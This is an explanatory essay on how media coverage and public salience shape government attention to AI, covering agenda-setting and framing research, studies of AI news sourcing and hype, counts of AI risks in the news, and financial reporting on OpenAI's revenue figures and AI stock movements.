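# How media coverage and public understanding of AI affect government attention to it

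## How an issue reaches a government's agenda

Agenda setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people and officials think about, rather than on their opinions of those issues. Communication scholars and political scientists have studied it since the late 1960s, mostly in cases such as crime, war and pollution, but their concepts also apply to artificial intelligence (AI). They start from the premise that governments face far more problems than officials have the time and money to deal with, so some problems get onto the agenda and the rest wait. Signé (2026) describes this shortage of time and money in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a review for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington.

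Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) write in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that, in American government, separate communities of specialists work on thousands of issues at the same time, mostly out of public sight. Congress and the president take up high-profile issues only one or a few at a time. Issues usually move up to that level because new people have taken an interest in them, and large policy changes tend to happen there. Civil servants can therefore work on AI for years, for example by drafting technical standards, while Congress and the president hardly discuss it.

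News coverage of AI can lead to a law through several steps, but the process can stop at any of them. After news outlets cover AI, some readers and viewers come to worry about it. Their concern is how worried they say they are in surveys. For some, AI also gains salience, meaning that they come to find it important compared with other issues, for instance when they vote. Officials may respond with governance attention, which is the time and effort they give to AI in statements, hearings, inquiries and bills. Some of that attention may lead to a binding rule, which is a law or order that the state can enforce, unlike a pledge or a voluntary accord.

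Concern and salience are easy to confuse because opinion polls measure both. Pollsters measure concern by asking about one issue on its own. To measure salience, they commonly ask people to name the most important problem facing the country, as Gallup has asked Americans since the 1930s. Mueller (1996) likened this question to a contest in which respondents have to pick one irritant out of all the calamities in the news. An American parent in 1943 could worry every day about her children's school and still name the war when a Gallup interviewer asked. For her, schooling was an issue of high concern and low salience, and a politician who neglected it ran little risk of losing her vote. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, note that between 1942 and 1945 Gallup often asked for the biggest problem "other than winning the war". They warn that answers about war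 and the economy can crowd out other issues that interest the public.

Influence also runs from government to the press, and from the press to officials without passing through the public. When a president gives a speech on AI or a committee questions an executive, reporters write about it, so official attention causes the coverage. Officials also read the press, so an article can influence a senator without influencing any voters. Baumgartner and colleagues use the case of crime in the United States to show how hard it is to tell these paths apart. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it the most important problem, and congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. They could not say which of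 the three was the primary cause, since each fed the others. The same difficulty arises when coverage of AI and hearings on AI rise in the same months.

### Agenda setting and framing

*The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) quantitatively tested Bernard Cohen's 1963 idea that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw, journalism professors in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, interviewed 100 local voters during the 1968 presidential campaign. They drew names at random from the voter lists of five precincts and kept only people who had not firmly decided how to vote, because they expected campaign news to influence them most. Each voter named the issues they considered key, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, McCombs and Shaw sorted a sample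 of news into 15 categories of issues and campaign news, a method called content analysis. The sample came from the nine outlets that supplied almost all the town's political news: four dailies from nearby Durham and Raleigh, the New York Times, Time, Newsweek and the evening news on NBC and CBS.

Voters gave the main issues almost the same relative weight as the outlets did. The correlation was 0.967 for prominent stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect match. To check whether voters had taken in only the news about their own side, McCombs and Shaw looked separately at the 45 who leaned towards a candidate. In 18 of 24 comparisons, these voters' priorities were closer to the news as a whole than to the news about the party they favoured.

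These figures are less conclusive than they look. They cover only a handful of main issues, which makes a near-perfect correlation easier to reach. They also compare voters as a group with the news as a whole, so they don't show whether a person who read more about law and order came to care more about it. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that the correlations did not prove the effect, and that the coverage reflected to a considerable degree what the candidates chose to stress. Their best argument for influence was that voters had almost no other way to follow a national campaign. This is only partly true of AI. Many people use AI products and can judge them for themselves, but hardly anyone outside the companies can watch the development of advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose systems and the more capable ones their developers aim to build), so the public depends on the news to follow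 it, much as Chapel Hill's voters did to follow the campaign.

Agenda setting concerns how much attention an issue gets, while framing concerns which side of it people see. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them stand out in a text so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. His example was American foreign news during the cold war, in which journalists presented a distant civil war as the problem, communist rebels as its cause, atheistic aggression as the wrong and American support for the other side as the remedy. The same scheme fits the competition frame for AI, which presents AI as a race that a country or company must win. The problem is falling behind, the cause is a rival's spending or one's own regulations, and the remedy is more investment or fewer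 rules. A writer who frames AI as a danger can describe the same systems and recommend compulsory tests or a pause.

The way options are framed can change which one most people choose. Entman cites an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When people were told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everybody. When they were told instead that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22 percent chose it. Entman warned that a frame in a text does not necessarily influence readers, who bring ideas of their own. Counting frames in AI coverage therefore shows how outlets presented AI, but finding out whether those frames influenced readers requires a survey or an experiment.

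Two newspapers could run the same number of front-page stories on AI, one about rivalry with China and the other about lost jobs. Their readers might be equally likely to call AI an important issue but want opposite things from government. The line between agenda setting and framing is less clear in research. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how scholars went on from studying the prominence of issues to studying the prominence of their attributes, which comes close to framing. Framing may also affect whether public attention to an issue influences officials. Signé cites a 2024 analysis by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media influenced policymakers' agendas when people discussed economics but not when they discussed ethics.

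### Why attention comes and goes

Public attention rarely stays on one domestic problem for long. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, called this pattern the issue-attention cycle and used the environment as his case. At first the public takes little notice of a problem. Then people discover it with alarm and become enthusiastic about solving it. Once they realise what they would have to give up to make real progress, their interest gradually declines, and the issue ends up with little attention, though usually more than it had before. The political scientist Danny Hayes, in a passage reprinted by Washington Monthly, describes the same pattern in American news after a shooting, when coverage surges and then declines as journalists move on to fresher stories and the public turns to other things. If AI follows the cycle, concern will rise sharply after an alarming event and fade once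 people see that restraint would mean giving up money, convenience or a lead over rivals, with the problem still largely unresolved.

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon offered an account of why officials take up an issue at one moment and not another. In Signé's summary, three streams flow through a political system more or less independently: recognition that a condition is a problem, experts' work on proposals, and politics, including elections, lobbying and shifts in public mood. When the streams meet, a policy window opens briefly. Advocates with a proposal ready, whom political scientists call policy entrepreneurs, can then get it onto the agenda. For AI, this implies that a frightening incident will change little if nobody has a workable bill ready or if the governing party is hostile to one. It also implies an advantage for anyone who can afford to keep proposals ready.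 Khanal and colleagues, whom Signé cites, argue that large technology companies now operate in all three streams by steering officials towards some problems over others, presenting their own platforms as solutions, and paying for lobbying and research.

A focusing event, a sudden and visible incident that draws press, public and officials to a problem at once, can open a policy window. Birkland found in 1998, according to Signé, that much depends on whether the public is already interested in the field, how clear the event's causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to use it. The causes of AI incidents may be unclear. When an AI system contributes to some harm, its developer, the customer who deployed it and outside engineers can argue for months over what went wrong.

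Policy in most fields hardly changes for years and then changes a great deal at once, a pattern Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call punctuated equilibrium. In the quiet periods, a small circle of agencies and interests holds a "policy monopoly" over a field, protected by a favourable public image. Civilian nuclear power in the United States had such an image as long as people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse after opponents linked nuclear power to danger and environmental damage. On this account, AI policy should change little while specialists and industry control it and most people see AI as progress. If AI's public image worsens, new officials will claim a say, and the rules could change quickly and substantially. Even a seemingly small event could trigger this, because pressure will have been building for years. The institutions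 that governments create in such a burst tend to remain after the public loses interest.

Peters and Hogwood's data allow a rough check on that last point. They logged 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government founded, replaced or abolished an organisation, and compared them with the Gallup answers. This activity peaked in the same decade as the issue's salience in seven of twelve policy areas, a decade later in four, and a decade earlier only in social welfare. After a peak, activity fell but stayed above its earlier level: in five areas, including defence, welfare and transport, it was on average 66 percent greater than before the peak decade. Decades are a coarse unit, and a government can reorganise an agency without changing what it does, so the match in timing is weak evidence that public opinion caused the activity. Activity after the peaks does suggest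 that government activity on AI, once it has surged, will settle at a higher level than before. Peters and Hogwood also treat crises such as the Second World War as separate from Downs's cycle, because people were unlikely to lose interest in the war out of boredom. Attention to AI may also not fade as the cycle predicts if serious incidents keep happening.

### Talking, acting and binding

An issue can reach the agenda without leading to a change in policy. Signé describes later versions of Kingdon's framework that distinguish an agenda window from a decision window. A problem and a proposal come together in the agenda window. Politicians bargain over adopting the proposal in the decision window, where a veto or a lack of votes can stop it. The public may have little influence over that bargaining. Good Authority's *How policymakers ignore the public's priorities*, which draws on 268 histories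 of American policy since 1945, reports minimal correlations between the public's agenda and significant policy changes.

A government can respond to AI in three ways that people often confuse. Officials talk about AI when they give speeches, ask questions at hearings or issue statements of principle. They act on AI when they spend money or change what the government itself does, for example by setting up a testing institute, opening an inquiry or persuading companies to sign a voluntary agreement. They bind AI developers when a law or order requires or forbids certain conduct and an authority can punish violations.

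Evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for the others. A count of hearings measures talk, and Peters and Hogwood's count of federal organisations measures action. Neither shows whether anyone outside government had to behave differently. For instance, several of the crime programmes that the Johnson administration started in the late 1960s gave grants to state and local governments, and a grant does not by itself prohibit anyone from doing anything.

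Even a binding law may set a duty only in general terms and let an agency write most of the details. In a study of American laws enacted from 1947 to 1992, Lavertu (2013) found that public attention, as measured by the Gallup question, predicted delegation to the executive branch far more reliably than conflict between the branches did. The agency may write the details after most reporters have stopped covering the issue, while the companies it regulates are still paying close attention.

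## How AI news is sourced and what it says

Many AI stories begin with a company announcement. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), a factsheet by Brennen and Nielsen for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, analysed eight months of coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). Outlets also regularly covered promotional events, start-ups, buyouts and conferences.

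Hype can enter before a journalist has written anything. A company decides when to make an announcement, what to demonstrate and which test results to release, and reporters can rarely repeat the tests. For example, a company's claim that its system reads X-rays better than doctors do may be true for its own test images but false for those in an ordinary hospital. Governments also have technologies to promote. The Conversation's *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* reports that Canada launched a national AI strategy in 2017, has committed more than a billion dollars to it and funds organizations that exist to encourage the use of AI. When a story begins with a scientific study, the researchers may be hoping to attract their next grant.

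Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that 33 percent of the unique sources in the British sample came from industry, almost twice the share from academia. Industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, outnumbered government sources six to one, and 12 percent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. Dodds writes in *AI hype in journalism*, an editorial in *Digital Journalism*, that journalists covering automation turned from officials and administrators to technology executives once AI became the usual label.

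A university researcher quoted in AI news may have a stake in the product being covered. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. They recorded whether the people in each article had a stake in the AI product it discussed, and counted academics as having one if the article was about a system they were developing. Three graduate students also judged whether each article gave more weight to the benefits of AI or to its risks, failures and other problems.

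| People cited in the article | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% | 8% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% | 17% |

The differences are large, but the choice of sources may not have caused them. An article's topic could determine both its sources and its tone, since a reporter would call the developer about a product launch but the suspect's lawyer about a wrongful arrest. Of the 208 articles in the sample, 155 cited somebody from a company, 35 cited a politician or government source, and only 8 cited an activist. Seven of those eight gave more weight to costs.

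Reporters with little time or technical knowledge find it hard to challenge what a source tells them. The British factsheet's lead author, J. Scott Brennen, noted that news organisations had cut specialist reporting, including science and technology journalism. A general reporter with an afternoon to write a story may not know that a test was unrepresentative, or that an older and cheaper program does the same job. In Canada, Blottiere (2023) drew on 14 interviews to study how journalists' work and the organisation of the AI community affected each other, and found that early coverage used AI mainly as a catchword. Knowledgeable journalists can make up for one-sided sourcing by raising doubts themselves. Vicsek and colleagues found that a fifth of the articles that cited only people with a stake still stressed drawbacks, because the journalists supplied them. The share was 38 percent at the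 New York Times and 7 percent at the Wall Street Journal, though both figures come from small groups of articles.

Editors often write the headlines, and many people read nothing else, so a headline can undo a reporter's caution. In the three American papers, extravagant claims usually took up only a sentence or two, and they were linked to industry figures with a stake in the product. An editor who bases the headline on such a claim leaves out the doubts that surround it in the article. Several headlines in the sample, however, were about AI's failure to meet expectations.

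News agencies then sell stories to other outlets, and websites copy or summarise them, so an exaggeration that survived the first edit can spread much further than a later correction. Famous newspapers publish a small part of the AI news that circulates. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, searched a news database for 41 terms related to AI and retrieved 1.2 million articles from 21,383 outlets. When they kept only national news outlets on an established list, to exclude corporate and technical blogs, about 236,000 articles from 600 websites remained. The drop shows how much AI news lies outside the well-known papers on which most content analyses rely, but it does not measure copying or promotion, because the filter also removed small but serious outlets.

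### The dispute over hype

Nielsen, who directed the Reuters Institute when he wrote his essay, argues that the press helps build hype about AI. He says research suggests that industry leads the coverage, that the tone is generally positive, and that journalists often take claims about AI's present and future abilities at face value. He acknowledges that some outlets run alarming stories about killer robots, but he thinks the research contradicts the many computer scientists who complain in private of relentlessly negative coverage. Besides the British study, he cites a review of 30 published studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, most of which found largely positive evaluations of AI and an emphasis on economics. The British outlets often presented AI as a competent solution to public problems, from cancer to coffee delivery, and rarely asked whether it was the best one.

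A Canadian research team called Shaping AI came to a similar conclusion after analysing newspaper coverage from 2012 to 2021 and interviewing journalists who had reported on AI in those years. They found that the press praised AI's future capabilities and said too little about the business and government interests behind it. Nielsen quotes their finding that "very few critical voices are heard" in Canada's established media. *Freezing out* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) calls AI a "cold controversy" because the press criticised it so little despite its potential for disruption. This study and the Shaping AI report share authors, so neither independently confirms the other.

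Vicsek and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the American press. Their sample covers July 2021 to June 2022, ending five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Benefits outweighed costs in 46 percent of the articles, and the reverse was true in 37 percent. The coders also looked for hype, such as superlatives or comparisons between AI and the mastery of fire, and for disappointment, meaning statements that AI had fallen short of earlier promises. Most articles contained neither, and disappointment was more common than hype. One New York Times article used IBM's Watson, which the company had once promoted with grand visions, as a warning about technological hubris.

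The 208 articles mostly treated AI as an everyday technology. Nine in ten focused on the present, 57 percent mentioned something AI did well, and 53 percent mentioned its technical shortcomings. Only five raised the fear of mass job losses, and few mentioned a threat to human existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" rarely appeared, and the journalists who used them tended to be sceptical. Forty-one percent of the articles compared the present with the future, and most of those comparisons predicted improvement.

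João Magalhães and Rik Smit also doubt that journalists have systematically hyped AI. Their study, summarised in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, examined the New York Times, de Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. All three papers covered struggles over AI among governments, companies, experts and citizens, and often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. The recurring theme was what Magalhães and Smit call "open-ended technological inevitability", the idea that AI will change everything, though nobody knows how. Magalhães nevertheless argues that journalists have served the interests of large technology companies by treating AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who call for resistance.

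The studies differ partly because they cover different years. In the three American papers, the number of AI articles rose from about 2016 to a peak in 2019, fell, and then surged in 2023. The British researchers worked during the first rise. Vicsek and colleagues chose a year in the dip, when some commentators thought that progress in AI had stalled, so their results are weak evidence about the boom that followed. They cite some studies of that boom that found more emphasis on risk after ChatGPT's release, and another that found positive coverage still dominant.

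The choice of newspapers matters at least as much. The Wall Street Journal supplied 100 of the 208 American articles, and 58 percent of them stressed benefits, compared with 38 percent at the New York Times and 29 percent at the Washington Post. Without the Journal, the balance reverses, with 46 percent of the remaining articles stressing costs and 34 percent stressing benefits. But a business paper can report favourably on products that work today without predicting a revolution, and the Journal's language was no more extravagant than that of the other papers. Some of its articles even attacked AI hype.

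The researchers also counted different things. An article might open with the launch of a chatbot, quote the chief executive and then report that the chatbot makes up facts. In the British study, it would count toward the 60 percent of articles about industry news, and the chief executive would count as an industry source. In the American study, the coders might mark it as stressing costs. Magalhães and Smit might read it as another story that presents chatbots as inevitable. Definitions of hype differ too. Vicsek and colleagues identify a hype phase only when the language is extravagant and the number of articles rises, whereas Nielsen includes any coverage that repeats the industry's claims without checking them.

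The studies' findings are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Three-quarters of the articles in the American sample cited someone from a company, which fits the British research describing an industry-led debate. Companies have considerable influence over which AI stories appear and who is quoted in them, but whether the coverage is enthusiastic depends much more on the newspaper and the year.

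### Which dangers reach the news

Other researchers have counted the harms that journalists write about instead of measuring overall tone. For their study of 27 countries, Allaham and colleagues were able to download 42,853 English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify and categorize the negative effects of AI in each article. About 38 percent of the articles (16,312) mentioned at least one.

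Half of these 16,312 articles (50.6 percent) reported societal risks, which include lost jobs, other economic harm and political deception. A third (32.9 percent) reported legal and rights-related risks, such as breaches of privacy and discrimination. Cognitive risks, such as relying too much on AI, appeared in 14.2 percent, and unsafe content, such as child abuse material, in 8.3 percent. Existential risks, which include human extinction and loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.2 percent, and environmental damage in 1.9 percent. Articles on existential risk made up less than 3 percent of all the AI articles downloaded, including those that mentioned no harm.

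Societal risks received the most coverage in every region. The share of articles on existential risk was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 percent, and lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets reported existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning outlets (9.1 versus 6.8 percent) and environmental risks less often (0.7 versus 2.4 percent).

These percentages are rough. GPT-4o scored only 0.60, where 1 would mean perfect sorting, on a test set that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. The researchers therefore dropped six of their twelve categories and kept those in which the model found at least 70 percent of the relevant cases. Paywalls and dead links also blocked access to about three-quarters of the articles they wanted, so the sample leans towards free news sites. The order of the categories is more trustworthy than the exact figures, at least at the top, where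 the gaps are wide.

The same three researchers got better results when they sorted articles using a simpler list of seven risks, on which GPT-4o scored 0.90. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) applied this list to 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period. The share that covered socioeconomic and environmental harm ranged from 25.1 percent in Israel to 44.6 percent in South Africa. Malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, appeared in 38.6 percent of the Australian articles and 31.1 percent of the American ones. The countries differed significantly in every category except privacy.

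The two studies' results also depend on how researchers group risks. Environmental damage comes last in the 27-country study, where it has its own category. The six-country study groups it with jobs and inequality, and this combined category is among the largest. Anyone who cited only the six-country study could easily conclude that newspapers write a lot about AI's use of energy and water.

Left-wing and right-wing outlets can make opposite complaints that fall into the same category. In the American part of the sample, 36.1 percent of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9 percent from left-wing ones covered discrimination and toxic content. Right-wing outlets complained of bias against conservatives and of Google's Gemini, which had portrayed the founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down non-white applicants and a pregnant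 woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. When covering AI safety, right-wing outlets concentrated on mass harm and extinction, while left-wing outlets concentrated on weak safeguards in products such as ChatGPT. Only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from right-wing outlets, so a few prolific websites could have influenced those results.

These harms are much less visible in headlines. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a preprint on 20,581 news headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, classed 18.3 percent of them as positive and 5.1 percent as negative, leaving more than three-quarters neutral. Strongly slanted headlines mostly pointed to opportunities. Coverage peaked in October 2024 and January 2025, around major AI developments, and had declined by mid-2025. Two of the five main themes, investment and market growth, belong to financial news.

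A worrying article can have a neutral headline. An automatic measure of sentiment would probably count "AI to screen all job applicants at city hall" as neutral because it contains no emotional words, but some readers will find it alarming. This may be one reason why so few headlines were negative while over a third of the articles in the 27-country study mentioned a harm, but the samples also cover different periods and outlets. The most recent sample ends in July 2025, so none of the figures describes coverage in 2026.

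### Danger as advertising

Some critics regard warnings of catastrophe as hype too. Vicsek and colleagues borrow the term "doomsday hype" from Clea Bourne for talk that combines very high expectations of AI's abilities with an emphasis on disaster. According to these critics, a developer who warns that AI could end humanity is also telling investors that its product is extraordinarily powerful. The warning makes the developer look responsible. It may also lead officials to write rules for systems that don't exist yet, or to require licences that only large companies can afford, and to overlook products already on sale.

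Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher whose work Nielsen describes, argues that journalism about extinction diverts attention from present problems, including discrimination, inequality and the energy and water that AI consumes. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on AI ethics at Google, made a related argument in the Washington Post in 2022, when a claim that a Google chatbot was sentient was in the news. They urged journalists to hold the powerful to account and not to fall for seemingly magical systems that corporations hype for their own benefit.

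People who take the warnings seriously reply that many of them come from people with nothing to sell. In 1960, decades before today's AI companies existed, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote about machines that might pursue the wrong purpose faster than people could stop them. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about AI's dangers. Warnings can also hurt a developer by frightening customers and giving legislators a reason to regulate. And a warning may be true even if the speaker profits from it.

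Content analyses can test parts of the critics' claim. If developers routinely advertised through fear, it should be common in articles that cite only people with a stake in a product, but 71 percent of such articles in the American sample stressed benefits. This is weak evidence about the years since ChatGPT's release, because catastrophe hardly featured in the news before then. In the 27-country study, which covers those years, societal risks appeared in seven times as many articles as existential risks. Coverage of extinction has clearly not displaced coverage of other harms, although these counts can't show what journalists would have written without the warnings.

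This evidence does not settle whether the warnings work as marketing. To find out, researchers would have to record who voiced each warning and check whether investors or officials treated the speaker's company differently afterwards. Neither study by Allaham and colleagues separates a chief executive's prediction of disaster from a professor's. The critics have better support for their claim that a warning can benefit a developer than for their claim that developers warn for that reason.

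### Money from developers and funders

Some news organisations that report on AI companies also do business with them. OpenAI signed licensing agreements with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer in 2023, with News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal, in 2024, and with the Washington Post in 2025. These agreements let OpenAI use the publishers' journalism in its products or to develop its models. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 over the use of its articles, and in 2025 it licensed its journalism to Amazon. Publishers therefore have a reason to go easy on AI companies that pay them and to be harsh on those they are suing.

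News organisations also have a stake in AI because they use it. Dodds describes how staff at the Associated Press presented existing automation projects as AI, which helped them win funding and legitimacy. This made the newsroom a source of hype, and its managers may have found it awkward to publish reports that such tools don't work.

Little is known about whether any of this changes coverage, because none of the content analyses above compares an outlet's articles before and after an agreement. The American sample from 2021 and 2022 could serve as a baseline, since it predates all of these deals. The Wall Street Journal was already the most positive of the three papers, so favourable coverage there today would not prove that News Corp's agreement had caused it. The Washington Post was the most critical, although it belonged to Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, which develops and sells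 AI. That is a reason not to infer the tone of coverage from ownership alone, though one newspaper in one year cannot show that owners don't matter. A better test would apply the same coding to outlets with and without agreements, before and after the deals.

Organisations that fund journalism fellowships can affect AI news without seeing any drafts. In 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft paid for AI fellows at several American news organisations through the Lenfest Institute, a journalism charity, mainly to help the newsrooms use AI. Funders who worry about AI also support fellowships. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places early-career journalists in newsrooms, receives money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that also funds AI safety research. A newsroom that gains an AI reporter will publish more stories about AI, and if the funder prefers applicants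 interested in catastrophic risk, more of those stories will probably be about that subject, though all of them could be accurate. To detect this influence, researchers would have to compare both the topics and the tone of funded reporters' stories with those of their colleagues' stories.

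## How financial news portrays AI

Financial reporters write for shareholders, lenders and their advisers. These readers want to know whether a company will earn more or less than its share price implies, so reporters cover quarterly earnings, spending plans, valuations and deals. AI becomes news when it may affect one of these. A new model may win customers from a rival, and one company's spending on a new data centre becomes revenue for the company that supplies the chips.

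Financial news portrays AI mainly in terms of who gains and who falls behind. In *Scoop*, written for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) said that OpenAI's latest sales mattered because its rival Anthropic had dominated sales to businesses and OpenAI was catching up. Further down, she mentioned that Anthropic had warned investors that its technology could pose an "existential risk" to humanity. The warning came from Anthropic's prospectus, the document in which a company selling shares to the public must disclose material risks. Readers of financial news usually come across serious warnings about AI while they are deciding whether to buy shares.

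Financial news tends to present regulation as a cost. In CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026), the news agency Reuters attributed a fall in AI shares partly to election results that promised "greater regulation and a slower, costlier AI buildout". The phrase reflected investors' concerns but left out the harms that legislators hoped to prevent. Two months earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development, and AI and chip shares fell worldwide. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) quotes an analyst who said at the time that it would affect the economy if companies rethought their spending on AI.

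### From an investor pitch to a headline

Mills's article, published on 29 September 2026, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at almost $70 billion, more than 70 percent higher than at the start of July. She cited unnamed people familiar with the company's finances and could not immediately learn details of its expenses. Reuters soon reported the figure from its own unnamed source. Shares in Oracle, which supplies OpenAI with computing capacity, had fallen for four sessions in a row. They rose by as much as 8.27 percent that day, according to NDTV Profit's *Oracle Shares Spike 8% As OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Nears $70 Billion*.

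Within hours, people were citing the figure as evidence. In CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*, the analyst Gil Luria called OpenAI's growth "a very good sign for Oracle", because it made OpenAI more likely to follow through on its plans for computing capacity. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) repeated the outlet's earlier view that an August report of $40 billion was a sign of still-rising demand from businesses. Investors who bought Oracle shares were probably relying on the same unnamed sources as the reporters, so a jump in the share price may not be independent confirmation that OpenAI is thriving, even if it looks that way because they put money behind the idea.

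One claim about OpenAI's revenue became larger as more outlets reported it. Mills wrote that OpenAI had added more consumer revenue in the third quarter than it added in all of 2025. Reuters, citing its own source, reported that OpenAI had generated more consumer revenue in the quarter than in all of the previous year, and NDTV Profit repeated that version. A company whose annual sales rise from $10 billion to $14 billion has added $4 billion but generated $14 billion, so the Reuters claim is much larger.

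Nine days later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traced the difference from the earlier figure to accounting. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The earlier, higher figure came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. Both methods comply with American accounting rules.

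The Nasdaq index fell 1.25 percent on the day the Financial Times published its story about OpenAI's revenue. Oracle fell 5.5 percent, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 8 percent. Wheatley (2026) noted in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* that the market had opened lower before the story came out, so the story does not account for the whole fall.

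Annualized revenue, or a run rate, is recent revenue projected over a year, often one month's sales multiplied by 12. On that basis, a run rate of $50 billion means that a company took in about $4.2 billion in the latest month. It does not show that the company has ever earned $50 billion in a year, that its customers will stay, or that sales cover costs. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's actual third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion and that it had heavy operating losses, according to Sky News Arabia's *تقرير عن OpenAI يضغط على أسهم التكنولوجيا*.

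The smaller numbers are consistent with each other. OpenAI told investors that its run rate had grown 77 percent during the quarter, which implies a rise from about $28 billion to $50 billion. A company growing steadily between those levels would take in roughly $10 billion over three months. Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*, reported that growth then stopped, and that the run rate was still $50 billion at the end of November, when OpenAI had expected it to be nearly 20 percent higher. A projection based on the September trend would have been badly wrong within two months. Reuters had warned in its original story that run rates can mislead, but analysts use them to justify both share prices and infrastructure spending, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*.

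### Whether words move prices

Researchers have tested whether the tone of financial news affects prices separately from the facts it reports. *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment* (Tetlock, 2007) measured the pessimism of a daily Wall Street Journal column about the stock market from 1984 to 1999. When the column was gloomier than usual, the Dow Jones index tended to fall the next day, typically by less than a tenth of a percent, and then largely recovered within a week. The recovery suggests that the gloom did not reflect new information about what companies were worth, since such information should have kept prices down.

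Journalists also use more negative language after prices fall, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. But several writers took turns writing the same column, and between 1970 and 2007 the writer's identity alone helped predict the Dow's short-term returns. Because their schedule had little to do with the day's events, this is better evidence that tone itself affects returns. The effect is small and brief, and none of this research concerned AI.

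Labels can matter far more than tone. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that took internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the name-change announcement, the companies' shares rose about 74 percent more than market movements would predict, and companies that did little business online gained about as much as real internet companies. The gains did not fade in the following months. After internet stocks crashed, Cooper, Rau and other colleagues found that companies' shares rose when they removed internet references from their names. Investors seem to have rewarded whichever label was in fashion.

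Executives now have a similar reason to talk about AI. FactSet, a financial data company, found that about 300 companies in the S&P 500 mentioned AI on their earnings calls for the third quarter of 2025, the most in ten years. The count is a poor measure of what these companies do with AI, because it treats an executive who promises to use AI the same as one who already sells it or one who answers an analyst's question about it. Tania Babina and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using workers' CVs and job advertisements to measure companies' investment in AI. They found that companies that hired more AI specialists grew faster, though companies that were growing anyway may also have been better able to hire them.

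Some companies have made false claims about their use of AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for misleading claims about AI. Delphia had told clients that its AI used their data to help choose investments, but it had no such system. In January 2025 the SEC also acted against Presto Automation over claims about its AI for taking drive-through orders, because most orders still needed human help. That April, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million. They alleged that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere manually completed the purchases that Nate's AI was supposed to make.

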